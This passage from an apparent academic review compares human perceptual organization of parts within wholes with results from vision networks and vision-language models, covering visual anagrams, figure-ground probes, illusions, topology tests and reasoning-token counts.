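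The experimenter must also show that the effect is absent, and a nonsignificant result is not enough to show this. Sabary and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For the hidden shape made of twelve elements, the Bayes factor was about 3.4 in favor of no effect. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect would rise to 3.4 / (3.4 + 1), or about 77 percent. This is moderate evidence, and it still leaves a chance of almost one in four that the hidden shape had some effect.

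Even a real disappearance of the effect would not show that awareness produces it. The brain's response to identical displays varies from trial to trial, and a stronger response might both complete the large shape and make the display visible, without either causing the other.

An inference to the best explanation can combine both kinds of evidence with facts about how things look. It requires a fact about experience to explain and a reason why explanations without the proposed structure do worse.

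### Green's argument from structure constancy

Green makes an argument of this kind about structure constancy, in which an object seems to keep its structure while its parts move, as a friend's body does when she walks. Structure constancy differs from the ordinary shape constancy that makes a tilted plate still look round, because the friend's body actually changes shape.

He explains the stability by what he calls compositional structure. It consists of a division of the object into non-overlapping parts, the approximate shape of each part, and the approximate places where connected parts meet. Each joint is located relative to the parts, so an elbow stays at the same end of the forearm as someone walks through a room.

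To test whether people experience this structure, Green compares two changes to the same figure. One moves a limb around its joint, and the other moves the joint. He measures the size of each change by its Hamming distance, which is the number of grid squares that the figure covers in one version but not the other. For example, raising an arm might change 60 squares, while attaching it lower on the body changes 40. If people experienced only which regions the figure fills, raising the arm should look like the bigger change. Green finds that moving the joint looks less natural even when it changes fewer squares, and argues that the best explanation is that experience represents compositional structure.

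Familiarity with bodies could produce the same impression, so Barenholtz and Tarr used unfamiliar shapes in 2008. They rotated a part by the same amount in two ways: around its joint, or around its free end so that the joint moved. People more often judged the version with the unmoved joint to be more similar to the original.

Viewers might have reasoned about parts only after seeing the shapes, so Green also looks for effects of parts on other perceptual processes. A gray shape over a background that is half dark and half light can look like a transparent filter. If the shape has two natural parts that meet where the shade changes, it looks more like an opaque object in two shades. People seem to expect a single part to have one shade. It is hard to see why deliberate reasoning would make a surface look less transparent.

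People also appear to represent the shapes of parts separately from their arrangement. A man with integrative agnosia, known as S.M., could tell two objects apart when one part had a different shape, but not when the same parts were arranged differently, such as a cube beside a cylinder instead of on top of it.

This is good evidence that perception represents parts within wholes. It supports the marks of enclosed levels and preserved parts better than compound letters do, because an arm really is part of a body. The evidence that experience also has this structure is weaker. It depends on Green's own impression that one change looks more natural and on other people's judgments of similarity, and an unconscious representation of parts might influence both. All these displays were visible, so the experiments do not show whether the same representation could form without awareness.

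Green's argument also covers only two levels, the object and its parts. His definition requires parts that do not overlap, so an arm and its hand cannot both belong to the same division of a body, and he proposes that perception represents only one particular division. His argument therefore does not show that people experience a finger as part of a hand and the hand as part of an arm at the same time.

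## Tests of vision encoders: grouping, shape and compound letters in neural networks

In an artificial network, unlike in a person, researchers can read the activity of every unit, block one connection without blocking others, or turn down a single component. This makes it easier to test whether a network represents a finger as part of a hand and the hand as part of an arm, though most experiments so far have tested something else.

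Studies of vision encoders report three findings that are easy to confuse, and a network could show the first two without the third. Suppose a network is given a picture of a cup with the surface of a woven tablecloth. If it labels the picture "cup", it has a preference for shape over texture. If cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them makes it stop using that label, it is sensitive to arrangement. If it also encodes that this handle belongs to this cup, it represents enclosed levels.

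### How networks combine information across an image

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. With filters three pixels wide, a unit in the first layer responds to a region three pixels across. A unit in the second layer combines neighboring units from the first, so it covers five pixels, and a unit in layer *n* covers 2*n* + 1. At that rate, the network would need 112 layers before a single unit covered an image 224 pixels wide. Real networks shrink the image between layers, so the regions grow faster, but only the later layers combine information from distant parts of the image.

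A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch then collects information from the others, a step called self-attention. The network calculates a score *s* for how relevant each patch is, and gives patch *j* the weight

*w*(*j*) = *e*^*s*(*j*) / Σ *e*^*s*(*k*)

where the sum runs over all the patches. Suppose the patch with the cup's handle gives the rim a score of 2 and the table a score of 0, and ignores everything else. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the handle's patch takes most of its new information from the rim. The distance between them does not matter, and opposite corners of a picture can affect each other in the first layer.

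Both designs process an image in a series of steps, called layers, but a late unit might respond strongly when there is a handle somewhere and a rim somewhere, without registering whether they belong to the same cup. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. BagNets are layered convolutional networks whose units each cover only a small region of the image. The version with the largest regions, at 33 pixels, still correctly names 61 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, by adding up evidence from these regions regardless of where they are. Some researchers have designed architectures that explicitly represent part-whole trees, but the networks in these studies don't.

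### Texture, compound letters and silhouettes

The early experiments mostly measured preference for shape or texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined one thing's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. According to Doshi and colleagues, people identify such pictures by shape about 95 percent of the time, whereas ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, classifies them by texture on 70 to 80 percent of trials.

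In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked where this preference comes from. They defined shape bias as the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Their ResNet-50's answers matched the shape on 11.7 percent of trials and the texture on 48.4 percent, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5 percent. This score excludes the remaining 40 percent of trials, where the answer matched neither.

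Hermann and colleagues also made a set of compound letters, using the 650 combinations in which the large letter differs from the small ones. They drew each combination in five positions, for 3,250 images, and tilted every image by up to 45 degrees. They then trained ResNet-50 and an older network, AlexNet, to name either the large letter or the small ones. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet also learned it faster and from fewer examples.

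Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use large shapes, and their preference for texture seems to come mainly from their training photographs. Hermann and colleagues reversed this preference by distorting the photographs' colors, adding blur and noise, cropping them less severely and training for longer. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 62.2 percent, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent.

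The compound-letter result is not evidence for or against enclosed levels, because no network had to name both letters. The test also had no human participants and did not measure speed, since a network of this kind has no reaction time to compare with those of Navon's students.

Rezvani, Shekarizeh and Sabokrou (2023), in *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their networks on 3,000 images of plain circles and squares, then tested them on 4,152 compound figures, which were large circles and squares made of small ones. With only two possible answers, guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

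| Network | Small shapes correct | Large shape correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.2% | 53.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 75.6% | 62.2% |
| Global Advantage Stream | 56.4% | 86.3% |

ResNet18 did barely better than chance on the large shape. The third network, Rezvani and colleagues' own, blurs each image until the fine detail disappears and then applies two convolutional layers. Its results look more like a person's, but it closely resembles the coarse channel of the two-channel device in the argument against sufficiency. Rezvani and colleagues then ran it alongside an ordinary network and combined the two outputs, which improved accuracy on photographs. That design does not require the combined network to represent the small shapes as lying within the large one.

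In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested sensitivity to the arrangement of a shape's parts. According to Doshi and colleagues, the pair cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the pieces, which disrupts the whole shape but keeps most of its local outline. The title of Baker and Elder's paper states that deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) include similar images in a collection of tests based on psychological experiments. They report that such changes greatly reduce human performance but typically leave network performance largely unchanged. Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that a black silhouette can hide small differences in configuration.

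In 2021, Georgin Jacob and colleagues found that the convolutional network VGG-16 lacked people's sensitivity to line drawings that suggest solid objects. In 2023, Valerio Biscione and Jeffrey Bowers found mixed evidence for Gestalt grouping in neural networks, including grouping by proximity. Both studies concern what happens when simple elements form a whole, so they are closer to configural superiority than tests with compound letters are.

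### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues wanted a test that no network could pass by recognizing pieces alone. They used an image-generating model to make sixteen square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another. At each step, the model computed changes that would make the picture look more like a wolf, for example, and changes that would make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, then applied both to the same pieces.

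The test contains 72 such pairs, drawn from nine animals. A network solves a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, and its Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs it solves. Guessing would solve 1 in 81 pairs. A network that relied only on which pieces were present would give the same answer for both pictures and so solve none.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, and the scores varied widely:

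| Network | Type and training | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer, images with text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer, unlabeled images | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, labeled images | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, labeled images | 16.7% |
| Largest BagNet | Convolutional, labeled images | 5.5% |

People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and chose one of nine icons. The best networks approached the human score. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 name ImageNet photographs about equally well, at 75 and 76 percent, but SigLIP solved 56 of the 72 pairs and ViT-B/16 only 17. A network can therefore be a transformer and recognize photographs well, yet still fail most of the pairs. The BagNets' scores also make it unlikely that networks solve the pairs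 by using the places where neighboring pieces meet, because even a small region can contain such places.

The results distinguish sensitivity to arrangement from preference for shape. Three training methods that greatly increase a network's shape bias had little or no effect on its anagram score. Across all 86 networks, the two measures correlated at .64, so they share about 41 percent of their variance. A network can raise its shape bias just by using texture less, but that would not help it tell the wolf from the elephant.

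To find out how DINOv2 solves the pairs, Doshi and colleagues restricted self-attention in one layer at a time. The anagram score dropped sharply when each patch could use only patches within one or two steps of it, mainly when the restriction was in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant ones. ViT-B/16, which solves few pairs, depended less on distant patches.

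They also compared whole pictures at each layer of EVA-CLIP. In the early layers, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar representations than two wolves made from different pieces. In the later layers this reversed, and by the end, sharing pieces no longer affected how similar two pictures' representations were. This shift did not occur in ResNet-50.

This is good evidence that some networks use the relations between distant regions, and it bears on the second mark of nesting, mutual dependence. A patch that forms part of a wolf's ear in one picture may form part of an elephant's leg in the other, as Köhler would have expected. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the middle layers reinterpret patches in this way, but they compared representations of whole pictures. A more direct test would follow one patch through the network and measure how its representation differs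 between the two animals.

The loss of similarity between pictures with the same pieces is weak evidence against the third mark, the preservation of parts, because the pieces are arbitrary squares. Someone looking at the wolf would probably not notice them either. The test does not measure whether the network represents actual parts of the wolf, such as its ears. Doshi and colleagues say that they did not directly test how networks compose objects from parts.

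### Closure, convexity and scrambled pictures

Human observers group elements that enclose a space and tend to see convex regions as figures, without being trained to. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same tendencies in networks trained by masked autoencoding. This method gives the network images with many patches missing, and the network learns to fill them in, which requires no labels.

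Li and colleagues reduced the activity of a transformer trained this way to a few main dimensions and displayed them as colors. In a Kanizsa figure, the illusory triangle had a different color from its background. When they turned the disks so that the wedges no longer lined up, the triangle disappeared. Along a dotted curve, activity was similar at the dots and in the gaps between them. Activity was also similar across squares that were close together. When a convex and a concave region competed, the network's activity on the convex side resembled its activity on objects in photographs.

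Adding a margin around the picture reversed which region the network treated as the figure in one example, but not in two others. This reversal is the closest result in these studies to the fourth mark, reorganization of the whole after a local change, although a margin around the entire picture is not very local. The experimenters chose all the examples in these studies and gave no count of how often each effect occurs.

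Li and colleagues' other test produces scores. A network receives three images, one of them a photograph and the other two scrambled versions that keep its local textures but not its layout. For each image, the experimenters calculate the average distance between its representation and the other two:

*D*(*i*) = ½ Σ (1 − cos(*i*, *j*))

Here cos(*i*, *j*) is the similarity of two representations, with a maximum of 1. Suppose the photograph is at distances of 0.6 and 0.5 from the two scrambled images, which are 0.2 from each other. The photograph's average distance from the other images is 0.55, while the scrambled images' averages are 0.40 and 0.35, so the network's answer is the photograph, which is correct. Guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time.

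Thirty-two people did the same task over 16,800 trials. They saw the three images for 800 milliseconds and had two seconds in total to choose the most different one. Most networks trained on labeled images did worse than people, while several trained by masked autoencoding did better. This was true of both convolutional networks and transformers, so the training method seems to matter more than the architecture.

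Further training to classify photographs lowered the networks' scores. One convolutional network, first trained by masked autoencoding, scored 69.8 after this further training. Its score rose to 94.6 when Li and colleagues kept only roughly the strongest fifth of the activity in some of its layers. The same change raised another network's score from 62.1 to 88.1.

The scores above the human level deserve some caution. The scrambling method starts from random noise and gradually matches its textures to those of the photograph. To save time, Li and colleagues stopped after 10 steps instead of 100, so the scrambled images may have had leftover noise that a network could detect without using the layout. In transformers trained on labeled images, early layers scored almost 100 percent. Li and colleagues think these layers represent the layout and later ones discard it, which could be right, but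 we might also expect such scores if the scrambled images differed from the photographs in some simpler way.

The scrambling test and the anagram test are both meant to measure sensitivity to global structure, but they rank networks differently. DINOv2 is among the best networks at anagrams, while Li and colleagues found that it was significantly worse at picking out the photograph in the scrambling test than masked autoencoders and CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Keeping only the strongest activity greatly improved results with scrambled images but had no effect on anagram scores. The results may differ because a network can detect that a layout is disordered without using the layout to recognize an object. Sensitivity to arrangement may therefore involve at least two abilities.

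### Figure and ground inside transformers

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used linear probes on 25 transformers to measure the tendencies that Li and colleagues had illustrated. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a fixed weighted sum of the numbers representing one patch to classify it as figure or ground. If a probe succeeds, the information is already present in a form that later layers could easily use.

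The experimenters trained the probes on photographs with one main object. On new photographs, the probes were right for 95.8 to 98.2 percent of patches, while a rule based only on a patch's position was right for 79.8 percent. The experimenters then applied the same probes, without further training, to artificial images that isolated particular cues. The last column shows how well the best probe did when trained directly on such images.

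| Images | Best and worst network | Best simple rule | Best after direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with textures replaced | 98.6% and 85.8% | 94.4% | 99.7% |
| Surrounded shape | 98.6% and 78.7% | 72.1% | 99.9% |
| Convex against concave region | 73.0% and 55.5% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| Symmetrical columns | 56.7% and 50.1% | 52.3% | 81.8% |
| Parallel stripes | 65.2% and 49.8% | 62.7% | 91.8% |

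A rule based on the area of each region did almost as well as most of the networks on replaced textures, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The surrounded shapes are better evidence, since they were unfamiliar and simple rules did poorly on them. Convexity had a smaller effect. The masked autoencoder closest to the one in Li and colleagues' examples scored 64.4 percent, so its bias toward convex regions is weaker than the examples suggest.

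The last column shows that networks represent symmetry, convexity and parallel edges much better than the probes for figure and ground suggest. The networks seem to encode this information without linking it closely to what counts as a figure. The study did not directly compare networks with people, and it notes that researchers dispute how much symmetry affects figure and ground in human vision.

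A probe cannot show that the network uses the information. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) addressed this by changing a network and observing the effect. They used BEiT, which fills in a missing patch by choosing from a fixed set of visual tokens, each standing for a small piece of image. They made 10,000 images of darts, four-sided shapes with a notch in one side, and hid the notch. The visible edges suggested a notch, but BEiT usually filled it in to make a solid triangle.

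Each layer of BEiT has several attention heads, which carry out self-attention in parallel and add their results to a shared total. Because the results add up, Arnold and Gröbner could calculate how much each head favored tokens for a filled notch over tokens for an empty one. One head in the first layer, L0H9, consistently but weakly favored the triangle. In later layers, some heads favored the triangle and others the notch, and the total clearly favored the triangle only in the last layer.

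Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the output of head L0H9 by 0.3 and left everything else unchanged. BEiT's predictions moved from the triangle toward the dart, and it restored the notch. They conclude that the head creates an early bias that influences the outcome of a later competition. The experiment is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the head affects what the network does. But it tested only one network and one artificial shape. No people completed the same darts, so we don't know whether people would also have drawn triangles.

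The two 2026 studies measured different things, which may be why they appear to disagree about where figure-ground organization happens. Probes did best in the middle layers at detecting whether a visible patch belonged to an object, while Arnold and Gröbner, who tracked what BEiT would put in a hidden patch, found that its preference became clear only in the last.

Both studies provide some evidence of the dependence between a region and its surroundings that the second mark requires. How BEiT fills the notch depends on an overall preference as well as on nearby edges. Turning down L0H9 does not test the fourth mark, because it changes the network rather than the picture. Neither study tests enclosed levels in Metzinger's sense, because a surrounded shape is not part of its background.

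### Relations between parts

Evidence for nested levels would have to show that a network represents which parts belong to which whole. According to *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), the patches most similar to a given patch tend to lie on the same object. The patches most similar to one on the cup's handle, for example, should be on the cup rather than the table. This kind of grouping gives us one level, the object.

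Similarity between patches does not tell us which is part of which, because similarity works the same in both directions. A handle is as similar to a rim as the rim is to the handle, whereas a handle is part of a cup but not the other way round. An experimenter could build a tree by joining the most similar patches first, but, like Froyen and colleagues' model of dot grouping, this procedure would produce a tree from any set of patches, whether or not the network represented one.

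Biscione and colleagues gave fifteen convolutional networks and transformers nine of the thirty tests in their collection. One test compares moving a part of an object without altering its relation to the other parts with changing that relation, for example from "above" to "below". People are much more sensitive to the change in relation, but the networks' representations did not change more when the relation changed than when it stayed the same.

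The same networks did better on some other tests. Like people, they treated a partly hidden shape as more similar to the complete shape than to one with a notch cut out. But they mostly failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion and gave mixed results for the Ebbinghaus illusion. In both illusions, people perceive a part differently because of what is around it, so these results count against the second mark. For each network, Biscione and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes the failures more convincing and the successes less so. They describe their analysis as superficial and expect that researchers could build networks that pass many of the tests.

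A network could register that one block is above another without representing the object they form, so sensitivity to relations does not establish enclosure. A photograph of two people shaking hands would make a better test. An experimenter could train a probe to predict whether two patches belong to the same finger, hand, arm or person, and then test it on new pairs of people. Because one person's finger touches the other's hand, a network that groups patches by distance would often be wrong, and one that groups them by appearance could not tell the two hands apart. If the probe was right at all four levels, the experimenter could edit the components it relied on, as Arnold and Gröbner did, and find out whether the network then assigned the finger to the wrong person.

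## Tests of vision-language models: global perception and the missing reaction time

A vision-language model produces text, so an experimenter can ask it which finger in a photograph belongs to which person. Many tasks designed for people work on these models with few changes. But a correct answer is weaker evidence from a model than from a person, because the component that produces the answer was trained mostly on text.

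### From image patches to an answer

*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A small projection network converts the vision encoder's numbers for each image patch into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives these converted numbers with the question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

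Information about the whole image can be lost before it reaches the language model. Software may resize the picture or cut it up to suit the encoder, which can distort its layout. Encoders trained to match images with captions may drop structure that captions rarely mention. Some systems discard part of the encoder's output to save computation.

The language model can fill such gaps with what it learned from text. Many descriptions of the Müller-Lyer illusion state that its two lines are equally long. A model that recognizes the figure can repeat this without comparing the lines.

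Experimenters can detect such answers by changing the figure. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) modifies classic illusions to create real differences in length, size or orientation, and includes control images without the elements that cause the illusion. A model that compares the lines should change its answer when one of them really is longer. According to *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), models tend to keep their original answer.

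*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two current models from one developer. Both reported many illusions in the same direction as people do, even when the prompt included the true answer. But with the Kanizsa figure and several motion illusions, they gave the same answers for control images that produce no illusion in people. A model that reports a Kanizsa triangle may therefore have learned how people describe the figure.

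This makes a model's reports weaker evidence than a person's. Experimenters can assume that a person who says a row of dots looks like pairs has looked at the dots, but they have to show that a model's answer depends on the image at all.

### Closure and similarity in 45 models

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared models with people on four tasks. They tested 15 vision encoders and 30 foundation models that answer in text. Seven of the foundation models were open, and the other 23 were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The human data came from earlier studies.

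| Task | Images | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a black silhouette, from sixteen options | 80 | Every response from ten people |
| Pick the odd one out of three colors | 120 | Similarity judgments from twenty online workers |
| Pick the odd one out of three objects | 500 | People's most common choice |
| Count the colors of dots in a scatterplot | 40 | An estimated limit of 6 to 12 colors |

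The silhouette task was meant to test closure, and the other tasks were meant to test similarity. Accuracy and human likeness could be compared only on the silhouette task, because each silhouette has a correct name regardless of what people answered.

Accuracy is the proportion of silhouettes that a model names correctly. To measure human likeness, Athreya and Malladi calculated whether a model fails on the same silhouettes as people:

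κ = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected))

If eight of the ten people recognized a silhouette, a model scores 0.8 if it also recognizes it and 0.2 if it doesn't. *c*(observed) is the average score over all silhouettes, and *c*(expected) is what that average would be if the model's errors were unrelated to people's.

Suppose a model names 80 percent of the silhouettes correctly and people name 72 percent. Then *c*(expected) is 0.80 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.28, or about 0.63. If *c*(observed) is 0.80, κ is 0.17 / 0.37, or about 0.46. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489, which Athreya and Malladi treat as the ceiling. These are some of the results:

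| | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| CLIP (encoder) | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (open model) | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the ceiling for κ. Accuracy depends on how many errors a model makes, while κ depends on whether it makes them on the same images as people. Correctly naming a silhouette that most people get wrong therefore raises a model's accuracy but makes its errors less like people's.

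The study's title overstates the conflict. Across all the models, the rankings by accuracy and by κ had a correlation of .38, so more accurate models tended to make errors that were slightly more like people's. The test also used only 80 silhouettes, so small differences between models mean little. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy, for example, runs from 69 to 85 percent.

The task also probably doesn't measure closure. A filled silhouette has a complete outline, so it has no gaps to close. A model could also recognize an elephant from its trunk alone, and Baker and Elder found that networks often rely on local pieces of outline. A better test of closure would use broken outlines, with the same fragments rearranged as a control.

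On the similarity tasks, GPT-5.4 Pro agreed with people on 76.7 percent of the color sets. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed on 31.9 percent, less than it would have scored by always choosing the same position. GPT-5.5 had the highest score with objects, 56.2 percent, while people repeated their own most common choice 86.3 percent of the time. Accuracy at counting colors did not reflect the human limit in any family of models.

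None of the seven open models did better with objects than a model that always chose the same position. Athreya and Malladi infer that little of the organization in the models' vision encoders reaches their answers. This may be right, but the comparison favored the encoders because they received each object as a separate image, while the language models received all three in one numbered picture and had to separate them first.

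Odd-one-out tasks, such as the one in Turini and Võ's study of household objects, also measure what people consider similar, and two things can be similar without looking like a group. None of the four tasks requires a model to represent one unit inside another, so even a perfect score would leave the first mark of nesting untested.

### Global structure and distant parts

Zhou and colleagues wanted a test of global perception that no model could pass using local cues. They chose topology, the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as whether lines connect and how many holes they enclose. A small region of a maze-like drawing shows gaps and junctions, but not whether two lines meet elsewhere.

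The researchers generated random drawings in three topological categories and asked the same multiple-choice question about each. Two of the five options were never correct. Random guessing would give 20 percent accuracy, and a model that ignored the drawing but always chose one of the three valid options would score 33.3 percent.

On the 300 simplest drawings, the seven models scored between 12 and 33.3 percent:

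| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| o3 | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% |

Each model chose the five options in nearly the same proportions for every category of drawing, so its answers seem not to have depended on the drawing.

Zhou and colleagues also observe that the more powerful models within a family scored lower, and suggest that reasoning in words may distort perception. The scores do not support this explanation, because the trend may reflect only which letters the models prefer. If a model's answers are unrelated to the drawing, its accuracy is a third of the proportion of its answers that are valid options. For o3, 12 percent accuracy would then mean that it chose a valid option 36 percent of the time.

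The study reports no human scores, so it does not show how easily people would see the difference. The simplest drawings are only 29 pixels wide. An encoder with 16-pixel patches would cover such a drawing with four patches unless software enlarged it first. The failure may have as much to do with how the models receive small images as with global structure.

In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini, o3 and several open models can combine evidence from distant parts of an image. One of their tasks comes close to testing parts within a whole. A model sees an object made of two to six joined shapes, then a second picture in which the whole object may have moved, turned or changed size. In half the pairs, one of the shapes has also shifted relative to the others, which makes the whole a different object.

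No model did significantly better than chance. The only human comparison was an evaluator from Berman and Deng's team, who made no mistakes. Green's argument about structure constancy relied on the same contrast between changes that preserve the relations among parts and changes that do not. By this test, the models did not reliably represent those relations.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini improved by 12 to 17 percentage points when the shapes did not touch, or when the object stayed in the same place. Berman and Deng suggest that models handle relations between separate things better than relations within a connected object. If so, the models have the most difficulty where nesting matters.

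In another task, the models had to follow a wire from a numbered port to a component, with about a 14 percent chance of guessing correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 27 percent, when all the wires were the same color. The human evaluator scored 99.5 percent on the main version, which used several colors. Nearly every model did better when each wire had its own color, because it could then match the two ends without tracing the path between them. Good continuation lets people see a wire as one line through a crossing, but these models showed little sign of it. The abstract of a later version of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports similar failures in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

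The broadest comparison with people used older models. Between August and November 2024, researchers ran 51 tests from six collections on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine were clinical tests for patients with visual problems, and 22 came from the collection by Biscione and colleagues. The researchers compared the models with published norms or with 60 people tested online.

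A patient who scores more than two standard deviations below the healthy average counts as impaired. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. All three did well at naming ordinary objects. They also named separate letters and shapes about as well as people do, but did much worse when the letters or shapes overlapped. All three scored below chance when matching partly hidden shapes.

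These models recognized objects despite poor perceptual organization, whereas patients with integrative agnosia often fail to recognize objects because of it. Naming a cup is therefore poor evidence that a model has organized the picture into a cup with parts.

Newer models have replaced all three, and failures from 2024 may not apply to them. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among 31 red L's and black T's. GPT-4o was right half the time, no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98 percent of the time. Better search does not show that perceptual organization has also improved, but it is a reason to repeat the old tests before drawing conclusions about current models.

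### Reasoning tokens

The students Navon tested made few errors, so most of the evidence for a global advantage comes from differences in response time. A vision-language model has no equivalent measure, because when it answers without deliberating, it performs much the same sequence of calculations whether the large and small letters match or conflict. The time until the answer appears also depends on hardware and server load.

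In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) used people's reaction times to predict models' errors. People and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looked for the one drawing of six that broke a geometric rule. The longer people took with a rule, the less accurate the models were (*r* = −.73). But the models also did worse on rules where people made more errors, so people's slower responses and the models' errors may both reflect the difficulty of the rule. Human reaction times can identify tasks that a model is likely to get wrong, but they do not measure the order in which it processes an image.

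Wick instead counted reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. A model that has to search a display item by item should write more when there are more items. In an easy search, for a red T among black ones, the token count hardly changed as the display grew. In the harder search, when the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about 5 more tokens for each additional item. Across sixteen conditions, its token counts correlated at .73 with human reaction times from an earlier study.

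The resemblance does not hold when there is no target. People took 25.7 milliseconds per item when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, writing about 2.9 tokens per item when the target was absent and 5.0 when it was present. The extra tokens may have been justification for a target it had already found.

Models also differ in how much reasoning they write. Claude Opus 4.8 sets its own reasoning length, and in the hard search it typically wrote about five tokens per display. When both models had to confirm that there was no tilted bar among vertical ones, GPT-5.5 made no errors but wrote a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 for the reverse task. Claude wrote almost nothing and was right on only 51 of 100 trials. The difficulty appeared in GPT-5.5's token count and in Claude's errors, so measuring only tokens or only errors would have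 missed it in one of the models.

Reasoning tokens can serve as a proxy for the effort of a deliberate search, but not for the first few hundred milliseconds of vision, because the model starts to write after the encoder has processed the image. If GPT-5.5 wrote more about a large H made of small S's than about a large S made of small S's, this would show that the conflict between the letters made the answer harder to work out, but not which level the encoder represented first. A model might also write more about a busy picture just because there is more to describe, as Wick acknowledges.

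### Degraded images

An experimenter can also blur an image or add noise to it until the model makes errors. The level at which errors appear would be the model's equivalent of the exposure times that Greene and Oliva measured in people.

Wick used blur to test whether GPT-5.5 wrote more about crowded displays because their many small letters were hard to read. Wick kept the arrangement and colors the same but blurred the strokes that distinguish a T from an L. Slight blur did not make GPT-5.5 write more, but severe blur did. GPT-5.5's effort on normal displays therefore did not come mainly from reading small shapes. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote too little for a similar comparison, so the result comes from only one model.

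Blur would be a misleading substitute for exposure time in a test of compound letters, because it erases the small letters first, so any network would show a global advantage. The experimenter would at least have to compare each level with a letter of the same size shown alone at the same blur.

A fairer comparison might limit people's time to answer instead of limiting the image. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) notes that people who have to answer quickly become much less accurate as a scene gains objects, because they have no time to search it item by item. Wick likewise treats a model's answer without deliberation as the closest counterpart to a brief glimpse. Experimenters could compare people's errors with models' errors directly, without converting tokens into milliseconds. This could show whether a model and a hurried viewer find the same displays hard,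 but agreement would not mean that they process the displays in the same order.

### Interference in accuracy

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, measured the effects of conflict between two features with the Stroop task, in which the name of one color is printed in another. People name the ink color more slowly and make more mistakes when the word conflicts with it.

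CLIP chose among sentences such as "The text says red". When the word matched the ink color, it identified both without error. When they conflicted, it still identified the word 97.8 percent of the time, but the ink color only about 20 percent. The word interfered with the ink color much more than the reverse, the same kind of asymmetry Navon found between large and small letters. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into meaningless strings, CLIP identified the ink color correctly about 78 percent of the time, so most of the interference came from the word itself.

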